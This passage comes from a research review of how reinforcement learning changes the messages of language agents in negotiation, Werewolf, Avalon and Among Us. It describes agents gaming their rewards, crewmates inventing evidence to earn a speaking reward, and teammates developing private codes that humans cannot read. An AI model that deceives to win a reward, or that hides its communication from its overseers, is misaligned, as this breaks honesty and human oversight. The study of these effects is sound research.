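- *Fairness* was higher the closer the two sides' utilities were.
- *Length* was the number of messages in the conversation.

With all three rewards, a conversation that ended without a deal scored −1.

One kind of agent wrote its messages one word at a time, so reinforcement learning could change any part of its wording. The other kind chose only a *dialogue act*, a short label such as "propose, price 150". A set of rules translated the partner's last message into such a label, and a neural network picked the label for the reply. A retrieval program then found a matching sentence in the human conversations and filled in the price. Reinforcement learning could change which act this agent chose, but not the sentences available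 to express it.

Recruited workers then chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how much their partner behaved like a reasonable human. Human partners scored 4.3 and reached a deal 91% of the time.

| Training | Word-level: rating | Word-level: deals | Dialogue acts: rating | Dialogue acts: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 75% | 3.3 | 84% |
| Utility reward | 1.7 | 31% | 2.8 | 22% |
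| Fairness reward | 1.8 | 75% | 3.0 | 68% |
| Length reward | 1.9 | 85% | 3.0 | 40% |

The word-level agents had learned to repeat a few sentences. The three most common made up 81.6% of what the utility agent said and 100% of what the fairness and length agents said. The utility agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. The length agent repeated generic remarks until its partner entered an offer.

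The word-level length agent did well on the measure it was trained on. Its conversations with people averaged 13.8 messages, up from 7.8 for the word-level imitator, and it needed only three sentences to keep people replying. The dialogue-act agent with the same reward asked more questions and wrote far more varied messages, but its conversations averaged 11.8 messages and ended in a deal less than half as often. The word-level agent did worse on things the reward didn't measure: it settled for poor prices, and people found it barely human.

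Word-level training did not always lead to repetition. He, Chen and colleagues also trained agents on Lewis and colleagues' task, in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls. On this task, the word-level fairness agent scored 3.2 for human-likeness and reached a deal 79% of the time. It mostly made reasonable offers that people accepted at once, so it had few chances to repeat itself.

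Dialogue acts restored variety in wording, partly because the program was built to draw on thousands of human sentences. They did not fix the strategy, however. The utility-seeking agent named a price and kept to it, and it reached agreement in only 22% of its chats, fewer than its word-level counterpart. The reported average utility of 1.00 for both agents must refer to completed deals, which closed at the agent's own target. If a failed chat counts as −1, as it did in training, the dialogue-act agent averaged about −0.56 with people, compared with −0.11 before reinforcement learning.

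The paper's explanation, which also fits the Facebook negotiator, is that insistence worked on the frozen imitator but annoyed people. The length agent shows the same fault in a sample chat, where it asks how old a $60 fitness tracker is and whether it works, offers $36, and then repeats that offer in new words each time the seller refuses. An agent with a hand-written rule to split the difference reached a deal in 75% of chats and got a rating of 3.6, better than any of the agents trained by reinforcement learning.

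Policy-gradient training favours this sort of narrowing. If the model already uses a sentence often, that sentence appears in many of the winning conversations, so its probability rises and it appears in even more. A rare alternative can't earn a reward until the model tries it, and the model tries it less and less. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a model trained to search for information stopped exploring while its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

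*RAGEN* (2025) describes a similar decline in models trained on multi-turn puzzles. Their reasoning was varied early in training but later converged on fixed phrasing, which the paper calls an Echo Trap. In one run, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at step 40, when the average reward still looked high, and the average collapsed at step 90.

Entropy can also rise. Jiang and colleagues treated a steady rise as a reason to stop training, and in *RAGEN* sudden rises often accompanied reasoning that had broken down. Entropy is low when a policy repeats one sentence and high when it mixes languages at random, but a value in between doesn't prove that the messages are good.

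### Varied messages that ignore the situation

Suppose a Seer picks one of four bland remarks at random each morning, regardless of what she learned in the night. Her remarks vary but carry no information. Another Seer always names the player she inspected, who is equally likely to be any of four. Over many games her remarks vary just as much, but in each game whom she inspected determines what she says.

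Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two cases with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the situation the model has read about, and Z is the text it writes. H(Z) is the total variety of its texts. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the situation is fixed, which is roughly what entropy monitors measure. I(X; Z) is the *mutual information*, or how much a text reveals about the situation. Both Seers have a total variety of 2 bits, enough to pick one option out of four. All of it is H(Z | X) for the Seer with the bland remarks, whose mutual information is zero, while all of it is mutual information for the Seer who gives names. An entropy monitor would therefore give the first Seer a higher score, even though its remarks are useless.

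Wang and colleagues call it *template collapse* when a model's text stays varied within each situation but stops depending on the situation. Mutual information would measure this dependence, but it can't be calculated exactly for long texts, so they use a matching test. They take the texts a model wrote for a batch of different prompts and calculate the probability the model assigns to each text under each prompt. If the true prompt usually gives the highest probability, the texts depend on their prompts. If the model has collapsed, the true prompt comes out highest no more often than chance, which is 1.56% with 64 prompts.

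They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, mathematics, online shopping and programming. In the runs they followed, the matching score fell well before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, a measure of this kind correlated with success at +0.39, and entropy measures correlated with it at −0.11 to −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so the matching test is a warning sign but no guarantee. Written reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where they tracked its length.

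Wang and colleagues explain that when all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the advantages almost vanish, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still affect the update as strongly as before. They measured these contributions and found that the reward's grew with the spread of rewards, while that of the other terms stayed flat. Those terms don't depend on whether a text suits its prompt, so over many such updates the model's responses to different prompts become more alike. Changing the weight of the KL penalty mostly kept the model near its starting point without making its text depend more on the input.

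They therefore dropped the prompts whose rewards varied least before each update. With PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, success on the box-pushing puzzle rose from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks rose by 6.9 points from 67.6%. Most other combinations of model and task also improved, though a few got slightly worse.

This may not carry over to games played by talking, for two reasons. First, the texts in these experiments were a model's own reasoning before it acted, which no other player had to interpret. Second, a wide spread of rewards is less informative when much of it comes from luck. In a puzzle on slippery ice, the advantage of filtering vanished once 80% or more of the moves had random results. Werewolf outcomes depend on six other players, so a deal that the village wins half the time has the widest possible spread even if nothing Ana says affects the result. The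 matching test does transfer easily, however. A researcher could take a Seer's speeches from many games and check whether they reveal which player she inspected.

### The Assassin who only agreed

Short, repetitive messages can also be the right choice. In another version of their Avalon experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained player in one role throughout, again rewarding only the outcome. They tried the Assassin, Merlin, an ordinary good player and an ordinary evil player. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, and its responses quickly got shorter as its reward rose. In the games the researchers inspected, it often just agreed briefly during the missions and votes, and focused on naming Merlin at the end.

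They interpret this as the model learning that most of the Assassin's talk has little direct value, while a correct guess wins the game. The rules support this interpretation. If the good side succeeds in its missions, the guess decides the game, and the Assassin can prepare for it by listening. Avalon doesn't eliminate players, so an Assassin who attracts suspicion still gets to guess. Talking also carries a risk of contradiction. The messages differ from those of the Craigslist agents because the part that mattered, the name of the player guessed to be Merlin, presumably still depended on what had happened in the game. Otherwise, reward could hardly have risen so steadily.

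However, saying little is safe only if the other players draw no conclusions from it. In *Beyond What to Say*, a paper on Werewolf agents that choose when to speak, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) point out that players treat silence as evidence. Someone who holds back may look uncooperative and attract suspicion, while someone who reveals too much may become the Werewolves' next victim. By the same reasoning, "I agree" is uninformative only if players in every role say it about equally often. If good players argue at length and the Assassin just agrees, the others can use that difference to identify the Assassin.

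The other players in this experiment were fixed, so they could not have learned to exploit the Assassin's brevity. Opponents that trained against this Assassin might identify it early and keep it off the missions. They might also feed it false clues about Merlin, since it no longer asked questions to get better ones. Agreeing to every proposed team has another drawback, because it makes the evil side rely more on the Assassin's single guess at Merlin's identity. The brevity was probably a good adaptation to the role and to these particular partners, but it is unknown how easily other opponents could exploit it.

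Further experiments could settle the question. One would train the good players against the fully trained Assassin and test whether it still wins as often. Another would make the Assassin speak at its original length. A drop in its win rate would show that keeping quiet had been helping it, while no change would show that the lost speech had been of no use to it.

A third would check whether the silence depends on the situation. The agent built by Tanaka and colleagues drafts several thoughts after each new message and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly it should voice each one. It normally speaks when the best rating reaches 4.0, or 4.3 if the players are waiting for somebody else to answer, and it always replies when the others expect it to. Its silences therefore depend on the state of the game. An Assassin with the same kind of judgement would stay quiet while the missions went its way and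 speak up when a vote was close or a teammate was in trouble. If it gave the same short agreement in those moments too, the agreement would be a habit that had not yet been penalised.

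## Private conventions among agents trained together

Agents trained together can also use silence as a precise signal. If every crewmate in Among Us stays quiet and expects the others to do the same, then whoever speaks must be the impostor. Silence doesn't mean "I am innocent" in English, so the convention works only for a team that learned it together. Sarkar and colleagues found their agents using it, and showed what made it advantageous and what removed it.

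### Learning to listen and to speak

Their version of the game takes place on a small grid of rooms (two by two in the standard set-up), with four crewmates and one impostor. Players see only what happens in their own room. Each crewmate has four tasks and sees nothing while working on one. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room, but must then wait before killing again. When a player reports a body, the survivors gather to talk. Each speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens a turn, and a newline ends the turn early. Then they vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but a tie removes nobody. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins once the crewmates no longer outnumber it.

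One player's record of a game can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the researchers chose RWKV, a language model that carries forward a fixed-size summary. Each new token then takes the same amount of computation however long the game has lasted. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version because larger ones were only slightly more accurate. After the same training in spotting impostors, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for a 7-billion-parameter version.

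The crewmates learned little about whom to suspect from a reward for winning. Even a model that had already learned to identify impostors soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals based on a survey. Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The answers have no effect on the game.

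The first signal is the *listening loss*, which training tries to make small:

L = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is a vote for the true impostor, and τ is everything the crewmate has observed and read so far. The loss is 1.10 if the crewmate gives the true impostor a probability of one third, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The program stores the impostor's identity, which serves as the label, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

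The second signal is a reward for speaking:

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message), where B = Σ π_k(q | τ_k)

B is the sum, over the living crewmates k, of the probability each assigns to the true impostor. If three crewmates each start with a probability of one third, B is 1. An accusation that moves them to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 raises B to 1.7 and gives its speaker a reward of 0.7. During training, an impostor receives the negative of this reward.

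Against an impostor that did not learn, crewmates trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won about twice as often as crewmates trained on the game's own rewards. The listening loss accounted for most of the gain. Crewmates trained without the speaking reward still shared their suspicions coherently, probably because talking becomes useful once somebody listens.

### How silence became a password

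When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes stopped talking. Each sent a newline on its turn, so only the impostor spoke, and everyone voted for the speaker. This won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, where the impostor had not yet adapted.

Sarkar and colleagues don't trace how the rule began, but a small chance difference in behavior would be enough to start it. Suppose three crewmates and one impostor survive, and crewmates send a bare newline in 60% of their turns while the impostor does so in 30%. A crewmate who has seen nothing suspects each of the other three players equally, at 33%. If one of its teammates then stays silent by sending a newline, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that this teammate is the impostor to 20% and raises the probability for the true impostor to 40%. If the teammate had spoken instead, the probability for the true impostor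 would have fallen to about 27%.

Silence is evidence of innocence, so the listening loss trains agents to treat it that way. The speaking reward then reinforces silence among crewmates, because a silent turn raises the probability that listeners assign to the true impostor. As crewmates fall silent more often, silence becomes stronger evidence of innocence, until a single spoken word identifies the impostor with certainty.

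The KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose the starting model opens one turn in a hundred with a newline. With a weight of 0.05, the value Sarkar and colleagues chose, an agent that always does so incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23, per turn. The penalty for two silent turns is 0.46, while turning a loss into a win adds 2 to the reward.

The rule fails once the impostor keeps quiet too. With no other evidence, each of the three crewmates has a one-in-three chance of voting for the impostor. The team's chance of ejecting the impostor is lower, because the impostor also votes. If nobody abstains and the impostor votes for a crewmate, the crewmates' votes can fall in 27 equally likely ways. The vote ejects the impostor in 5 of these (19%), ejects a crewmate in 15 (56%), and ties in 7. Ejecting a crewmate leaves the team one kill away from defeat.

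The crewmates found a second convention of this kind, in which they all waited in the starting room. They could then witness any murder there, or vote out whoever had left. But an impostor who knows the convention can wait too. Nobody dies, so no discussion starts. Nobody finishes a task either, so the crewmates get no closer to winning.

Both rules worked only because the team learned together and the impostor didn't learn. In cheap-talk terms, silence distinguished the team from the impostor only because the impostor had not yet copied it.

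### A teammate who never learned the rule

Freezing one crewmate fixed this. That player had trained only on the listening loss, using discussions written by the original language model, and it kept the same policy whatever its teammates did.

If one of the three surviving crewmates in the earlier example is frozen, the two that are learning stay silent while the frozen one and the impostor talk. Each silent crewmate votes for one of the two speakers, so it has an even chance of voting against its own teammate. The frozen crewmate hasn't learned this rule and votes on what it has seen and read. The convention used to win nearly every game but now loses many, so training no longer strengthens it. An accusation in English can change the frozen crewmate's mind, which earns the speaking reward, while a newline gives it little information.

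Some kinds of code are still possible, since the learning crewmates could in principle recognise the frozen model's style and vote for the other speaker. Sarkar and colleagues kept a frozen crewmate of the same kind on the team when they compared their training methods, so those comparisons don't show how well the trained crewmates would work with a stranger. In their sample dialogues, crewmates mostly accuse the impostor by name in readable English, which is evidence against an elaborate code. Some sentences are odd, though. In one game a crewmate says that it is Player Orange, when Orange is the impostor, and the team votes Orange out. Naming a player generally drew votes against that player, so a name may have worked as an accusation even when the sentence didn't accuse anyone.

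### Impostors trained to win

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors to beat the crewmates, trained crewmates to beat those impostors, and repeated the cycle. At each stage they measured how well the current crewmates did against an impostor trained to beat them, and how well crewmates could do after training against that impostor. The two figures were close after a few rounds, whereas a team that relied on the silent rule would show a wide gap. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run.

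The trained crewmates' win rate, near one half, is far above the untrained model's, and nothing in the rules makes one half the rate expected by chance. More importantly, their win rate fell little when the impostor adapted. Even crewmates from the first round, which had trained only against an impostor that didn't learn, still did fairly well. This suggests that the crewmates are hard to exploit, although the impostors came from the same small model and training method, and a stronger player might find weaknesses that they missed. The impostors did learn to accuse other players in turn and imitate the way crewmates talked, which sometimes fooled crewmates who hadn't seen the murder.

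An impostor of this kind discourages the use of passwords, because it can copy them, but it does not discourage codes that report real events. For example, crewmates might use a nonsense word to mean "I saw Green leave the room". An impostor could say the word falsely, but it could tell the same lie in English, so the code would be no easier to exploit than plain speech. A team can therefore have low exploitability even if outsiders cannot understand its messages.

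### Random tokens and stray actions

Another failure in the same study involved no agreement between players. When the KL penalty was too weak, all the models trained by reinforcement learning stopped using natural language after a few iterations. They sent random tokens during discussions and stopped improving, so the tokens weren't a useful code.

The other failure came from using one network for both moves and speech. The game gives each possible action its own token, like the letter of an answer in a multiple-choice test. Rewarding good moves made these tokens more probable in general, and they began to appear in conversation. The cure was a *world-modelling loss*:

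L = −log π(o′ | τ, a)

Here a is the crewmate's action, τ is the crewmate's history up to that point, and o′ is the text that the game prints next, such as a list of who is in the room. Predicting this text gave the model continued practice in producing ordinary sentences. It also gave the crewmates a style to imitate, and some of their messages came to resemble the game's reports, for example that Player Green was leaving a certain room. Another player can understand such a message without having trained with the speaker.

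### Playing with strangers

Researchers who study cooperative games call the wider problem *zero-shot coordination*, which means getting agents that trained separately to work together the first time they meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course, each of which can swerve left or right. Robots that trained together settle on one side and pass safely, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Two-player games with strictly opposed interests don't have this problem, because optimal strategies from different runs are interchangeable.

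*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for private conventions and illustrated it with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine. Agents from separate runs will match on those only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points, so a player facing a stranger should choose the tenth lever, which is the only one that differs from the rest.

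*Other-play* makes training favour such choices by changing what the agents maximise:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

J is the expected score of the two players' policies, π₁ and π₂, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1. In practice, each player sees the game under its own relabelling, so the two can't agree to pick "the third lever".

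Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own and the best possible score is 25. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32 and barely changed the score with the usual partner. When agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable, they scored 22.07 with unfamiliar partners if trained with other-play and 17.65 if trained without it.

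Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent from earlier work. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same recipe, so doing well with near-copies did not mean it could play well with people.

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and this rule survives every shuffling of the colours. The silent rule would also survive. Shuffling the players' names in Among Us would prevent the crewmates from agreeing to vote for Green every time, but it would leave the newline unchanged. Shuffling English words would not help either, because their usual meanings are the convention that a team shares with strangers. Training with a frozen crewmate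 suits dialogue better because it keeps those meanings in use.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that removing conventions can also leave agents with no signal to coordinate on. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents signalled by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with strangers, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play helped in most kitchens, but scores stayed far below those of partners who had trained together.

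People rely on conventions too. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much more often a Hanabi play succeeds than the literal content of the hints would predict. The excess was 26 percentage points for people on a competitive website. It ranged from 2 to 22 points for a series of artificial agents, the first of which was trained to read past moves only literally. The website's players publish their conventions and teach them to newcomers, but the silent crewmates' rule was a problem because nobody outside the team had any way to learn it.

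Agents that share a language can still differ in their conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without affecting the score, or subtract 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If the pair have no agreed meaning for the light, a guess based on it is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog.

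When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, even though its copies had no consistent convention to rely on. Newer models did not reliably do better. A shared written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the agents consistently remove the wall. But in games where partners could have worked out a useful signal as they played, the same instruction made them repeatedly choose the safe option.

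### Freeze the partner or train it

When an agent trains through dialogue with a frozen partner, the partner keeps its language, but the agent can exploit its habits, as the Facebook negotiator showed. If the partner also learns, it can correct those habits, but the two can also develop a private code.

Freezing a teammate runs into the first problem. Sarkar and colleagues rewarded speakers for any message that made the frozen crewmate suspect the true impostor, even if it was inaccurate, and the crewmates sometimes invented evidence. In the experiments of He and colleagues, where the opponent was also frozen, the trained model failed to generalize mainly when it played the hidden side. After 180 updates, its win rate in that role had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma, its training opponent, but stayed at 37.5% against a model it had not trained against. Its win rate as the majority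 side, which has to find the hidden players, rose by about 16 points against both.

Agents trained together as a team can develop private conventions, and the usual tests can miss them. Zhang and colleagues had one policy play every good-side role and rewarded it for identifying roles and for getting other players, including its own copies, to vote as it intended. In six-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. They then tested a nine-player version against nine different models playing the wolves, and the villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't merely exploited one opponent. But the villagers were always copies of each other, so the test can't rule out a private convention among them. The wolves also hadn't trained against these villagers, so they had little chance to discover and copy any signal the villagers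 used to recognize each other.

Blinded ratings of complete games give some reason to think the villagers reasoned from evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their score for inferring roles rose from 1.35 to 2.25. Their score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance, and some accusations remained repetitive or mechanical. A more direct test would be to replace some villagers with equally skilled agents from a separate training run. If the team's win rate then collapsed, that would show its success had depended on something only the original teammates shared.

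One compromise is to train agents with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists this and avoiding conventions as the two main approaches to the problem. Training with many partners does not always work, because a population that learns together can adopt a single code. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi, but agents from separate runs did not score well together.

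Freezing a partner's parameters may also be less of a safeguard when the partner is a capable language model that remembers earlier games. In Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues' *GlossoGen* (2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien while every character they sent used up time. When the time limit was tight and the agents could discuss each round afterwards, strong models developed codes that people could not read, without any training. A newcomer could learn such a code by watching the others use it, without seeing the discussions that had defined it. Some weaker models that never invented a code could also learn one this way. A capable frozen teammate might likewise learn the silent rule if it remembered enough games in which only the impostor spoke.

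## How messages drift away from natural language

Unlike a silent turn or a light switch, an English word starts with a fixed meaning. But if a speaker begins to use "left" to mean right and the listener adjusts, both get the same score as before.

### Two messages that can swap meanings

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, work this out for a very small game. A speaker sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the message and pushes one of two buttons. Both earn 1 if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise. What they earn depends on how each of them uses the words:

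| | Listener takes the words literally | Listener reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker follows English | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker swaps the two messages | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the speaker names the correct button, and q the probability that the listener pushes the button named. The expected reward is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

It equals 1 when p and q are both 1, and also when both are 0. Small training steps move each number in the direction that raises J:

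change in p ∝ 2q − 1

change in q ∝ 2p − 1

So each agent moves towards English only while the other follows English more than half the time. Adding the two lines shows that the sum p + q changes in proportion to 2(p + q − 1). A sum above 1 keeps growing, a sum below 1 keeps shrinking, and the gap between p and q closes in both cases. The pair therefore settles on English if p + q starts above 1, and on the reversed code if it starts below 1. (From exactly 1, both numbers go to one half, which is babbling.)

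Starting with a listener that understands English does not guarantee that messages keep their English meanings. Suppose the listener pushes the named button 60% of the time, but the speaker names the correct one only 30% of the time, so the two rates sum to 0.9. The speaker improves at first, but the listener moves away from English twice as fast, because it is right more often when it pushes the button that wasn't named. They end up earning full reward, with the listener pushing blue whenever it reads "push red".

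Freezing this listener would have preserved the English, since 2q − 1 would stay positive and the speaker would keep improving. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a speaker on communicative success and gives a similar reason for freezing its listener.

Jacob and colleagues keep the listener learning and add a second task with the rewards swapped, so that blue is now the correct response to a triangle. Each task has its own speaker, but both share one listener. Suppose both speakers start by saying "push red" at a triangle 30% of the time. This is usually wrong in the first task, which pulls the listener towards reversing the words, but usually right in the second, which pulls it back equally hard. The listener therefore stays at 60% for the moment, which is enough to teach each speaker the English words for its own task. As the speakers improve, literal listening earns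 more reward in both tasks and q rises to 1. The agents now settle on English whenever the listener starts above one half, however badly the speakers start.

The proof holds only for mirror-image tasks, speakers with identical starting points, and agents with one adjustable parameter each, so Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in a strategy game. An instructor network picks one of 500 common instructions written by people, and an executor network moves the army. The wording of the instructions is fixed, so only their meaning can drift. Both networks first imitated human teams and then trained together to win. One executor trained under a single set of rules, and another trained under three sets, with a separate instructor for each set.

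The researchers then paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. The single-task executor won 48.4% of its games and the multitask one 60.7%. Tripling the single-task executor's training raised its win rate to 59.2%. The multitask executor's advantage may partly reflect ordinary skill, since it usually won more with its own instructors too. A more direct test measured each executor's probability of building some other unit when ordered to build a particular one. Summed over the unit types, this was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one.

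Some words drifted more than others, which the researchers plausibly attribute to differences in unit strength. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in this game, so an executor that misreads an order for a swordsman as one for a spearman wins slightly more often. The reward then pushes the meaning of "swordsman" away from English, which is worse than leaving it free to drift.

### Structure, meaning and use

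Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar or fluency.
- *Semantic drift* is a loss of literal accuracy, as when a speaker uses "tree" for the ground.
- *Pragmatic drift* is a change in use. The sentence is grammatical and true, but the trained listener draws a conclusion from it that a person would not.

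Their speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick the scene described. Both earn 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers trained speakers in several ways, each alongside its own listener, and then collected 400 choices per speaker from people. These are the results on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time:

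| Speaker's training | Correct with its own listener | Correct with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, small weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reward used only to rerank captions | 83% | 86% |

A speaker trained on captions and then on game reward communicated worse with people than one trained only on captions, even though its scores with its own listener rose. Structural drift was worst without the KL penalty, where one message degenerated into "camping" repeated over and over. The average log-probability of the speaker's messages under an ordinary language model fell from −8.6 to −442, partly because the messages were so long. With the penalty it was −11.8, close to normal, but people still did worse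 than with plain captions.

The best speaker in the table drew 20 candidate captions from a frozen captioning model, and reward trained only a small additional network to choose among them. This network estimated how likely a listener would be to pick the right scene after each caption, and combined that with the caption's original probability. People did almost as well with its captions as with human-written ones that a program had picked as the most distinctive (87%). The main limitation, according to Lazaridou and colleagues, is that reranking can only choose among sentences the model already generates. A general language model might not produce a useful one in 20 attempts.

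Reranking does not rule out pragmatic drift either. To isolate it, the researchers had a reranker choose only among human captions of the correct scene, so that every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned on the speaker's side, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When both agents' vision networks could learn as well, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. It might have learned to take the sentence to mean, for example, a yellow hat or a darker picture, a change in meaning that checks of grammar and accuracy would not catch.

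### A translation game that lost its English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured both the harms and the benefits of drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already trained to translate using transcribed talks. They then trained together on photo captions, with no English captions to copy. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, while the second learned to predict that sentence from whatever English it received.

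The researchers scored both translations with *BLEU*, which compares a translation with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. B is below 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. If the reference is "an old man in a black jacket" and the translation is "a man in a black jacket", the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, B is about 0.85, and the score is 64. In practice the counts cover a whole test set. BLEU measures shared wording, so a good paraphrase can score badly.

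| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, translation reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Image reward added | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Fluency reward added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Fluency and image rewards added | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second agent raised the German score by 6.1 points without any drift, so letting the English drift added only about two points.

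The drift went beyond paraphrase. For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The message left out "man", yet the German sentence included it. One pair of agents came to use "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 development examples where the English reference had "child". Nothing in their training data linked the two words, so the pair developed this private convention during the game. The second agent often turned "punk" into the correct German word for "child".

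The fluency reward was the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model, which was trained on Wikipedia for the results in the table. The reward restored much of the form of English, and using a language model trained on photo captions brought the English score up to 25.05. But the reward depends only on the message, so it doesn't measure whether the message matches the French. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker who wants to report two elephants and a lion but says "democracy is a political system". The actual errors with the fluency reward alone were milder. The black jacket became just a jacket, in English and then in German, and the messages filled up with common tokens such as quotation marks.

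The image reward came from another pretrained model, which scored how well the English matched the photo. Combined with the fluency reward, it brought back the word "black", and the researchers found no more cases like "punk". On its own, it did little to improve the English score, since a jumble of the right nouns can match a picture well.

The two added rewards also improved the German. Restricting the messages to real English evidently helped the agents find a better solution, perhaps because it left fewer arbitrary codes to try. (A system trained directly from French to German still did better, at 30.73.)

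### The Facebook bots of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from the Facebook negotiation project, in runs where both bots were learning, before the researchers froze one of them. In one exchange, a bot wrote "balls have zero to me" and repeated "to me" until the end of the message. Its partner wrote "i can i i everything else".

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine Fast Company in July 2017 that the bots had received no reward for sticking to English. He suggested that they might develop a shorthand, such as saying "the" five times to mean that they wanted five of an item. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it changed the training. Fast Company asked in its headline whether somebody should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. By the end of the month, the Independent had reported that Facebook shut the bots down after they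 started talking in their own language, and other outlets described engineers panicking and pulling the plug. Batra called such coverage irresponsible and said that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI.

The bots' language had plainly drifted in structure, but it is much less clear whether it had become a code. In the translation game, the correct German showed that the garbled English still carried information. The negotiation paper reports no comparable test, such as changing the number of repetitions to see whether the partner's offer changed, so the repeated words may have meant a quantity or nothing.

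### Messages from large models

All these systems were small networks. A large pretrained model is much better at English when reinforcement learning begins. In the signalling game's terms, p and q are both close to 1 for common words, so a complete reversal is unlikely. Messages can still degenerate, as the random tokens in Among Us showed, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly find milder damage.

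In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters to act as sellers and bargain over contracts with frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. Each turn contained a few sentences for the buyer, followed by a formal offer in computer-readable code. The reward depended on the deal, with small deductions for unreadable offers and long negotiations, and nothing scored the prose.

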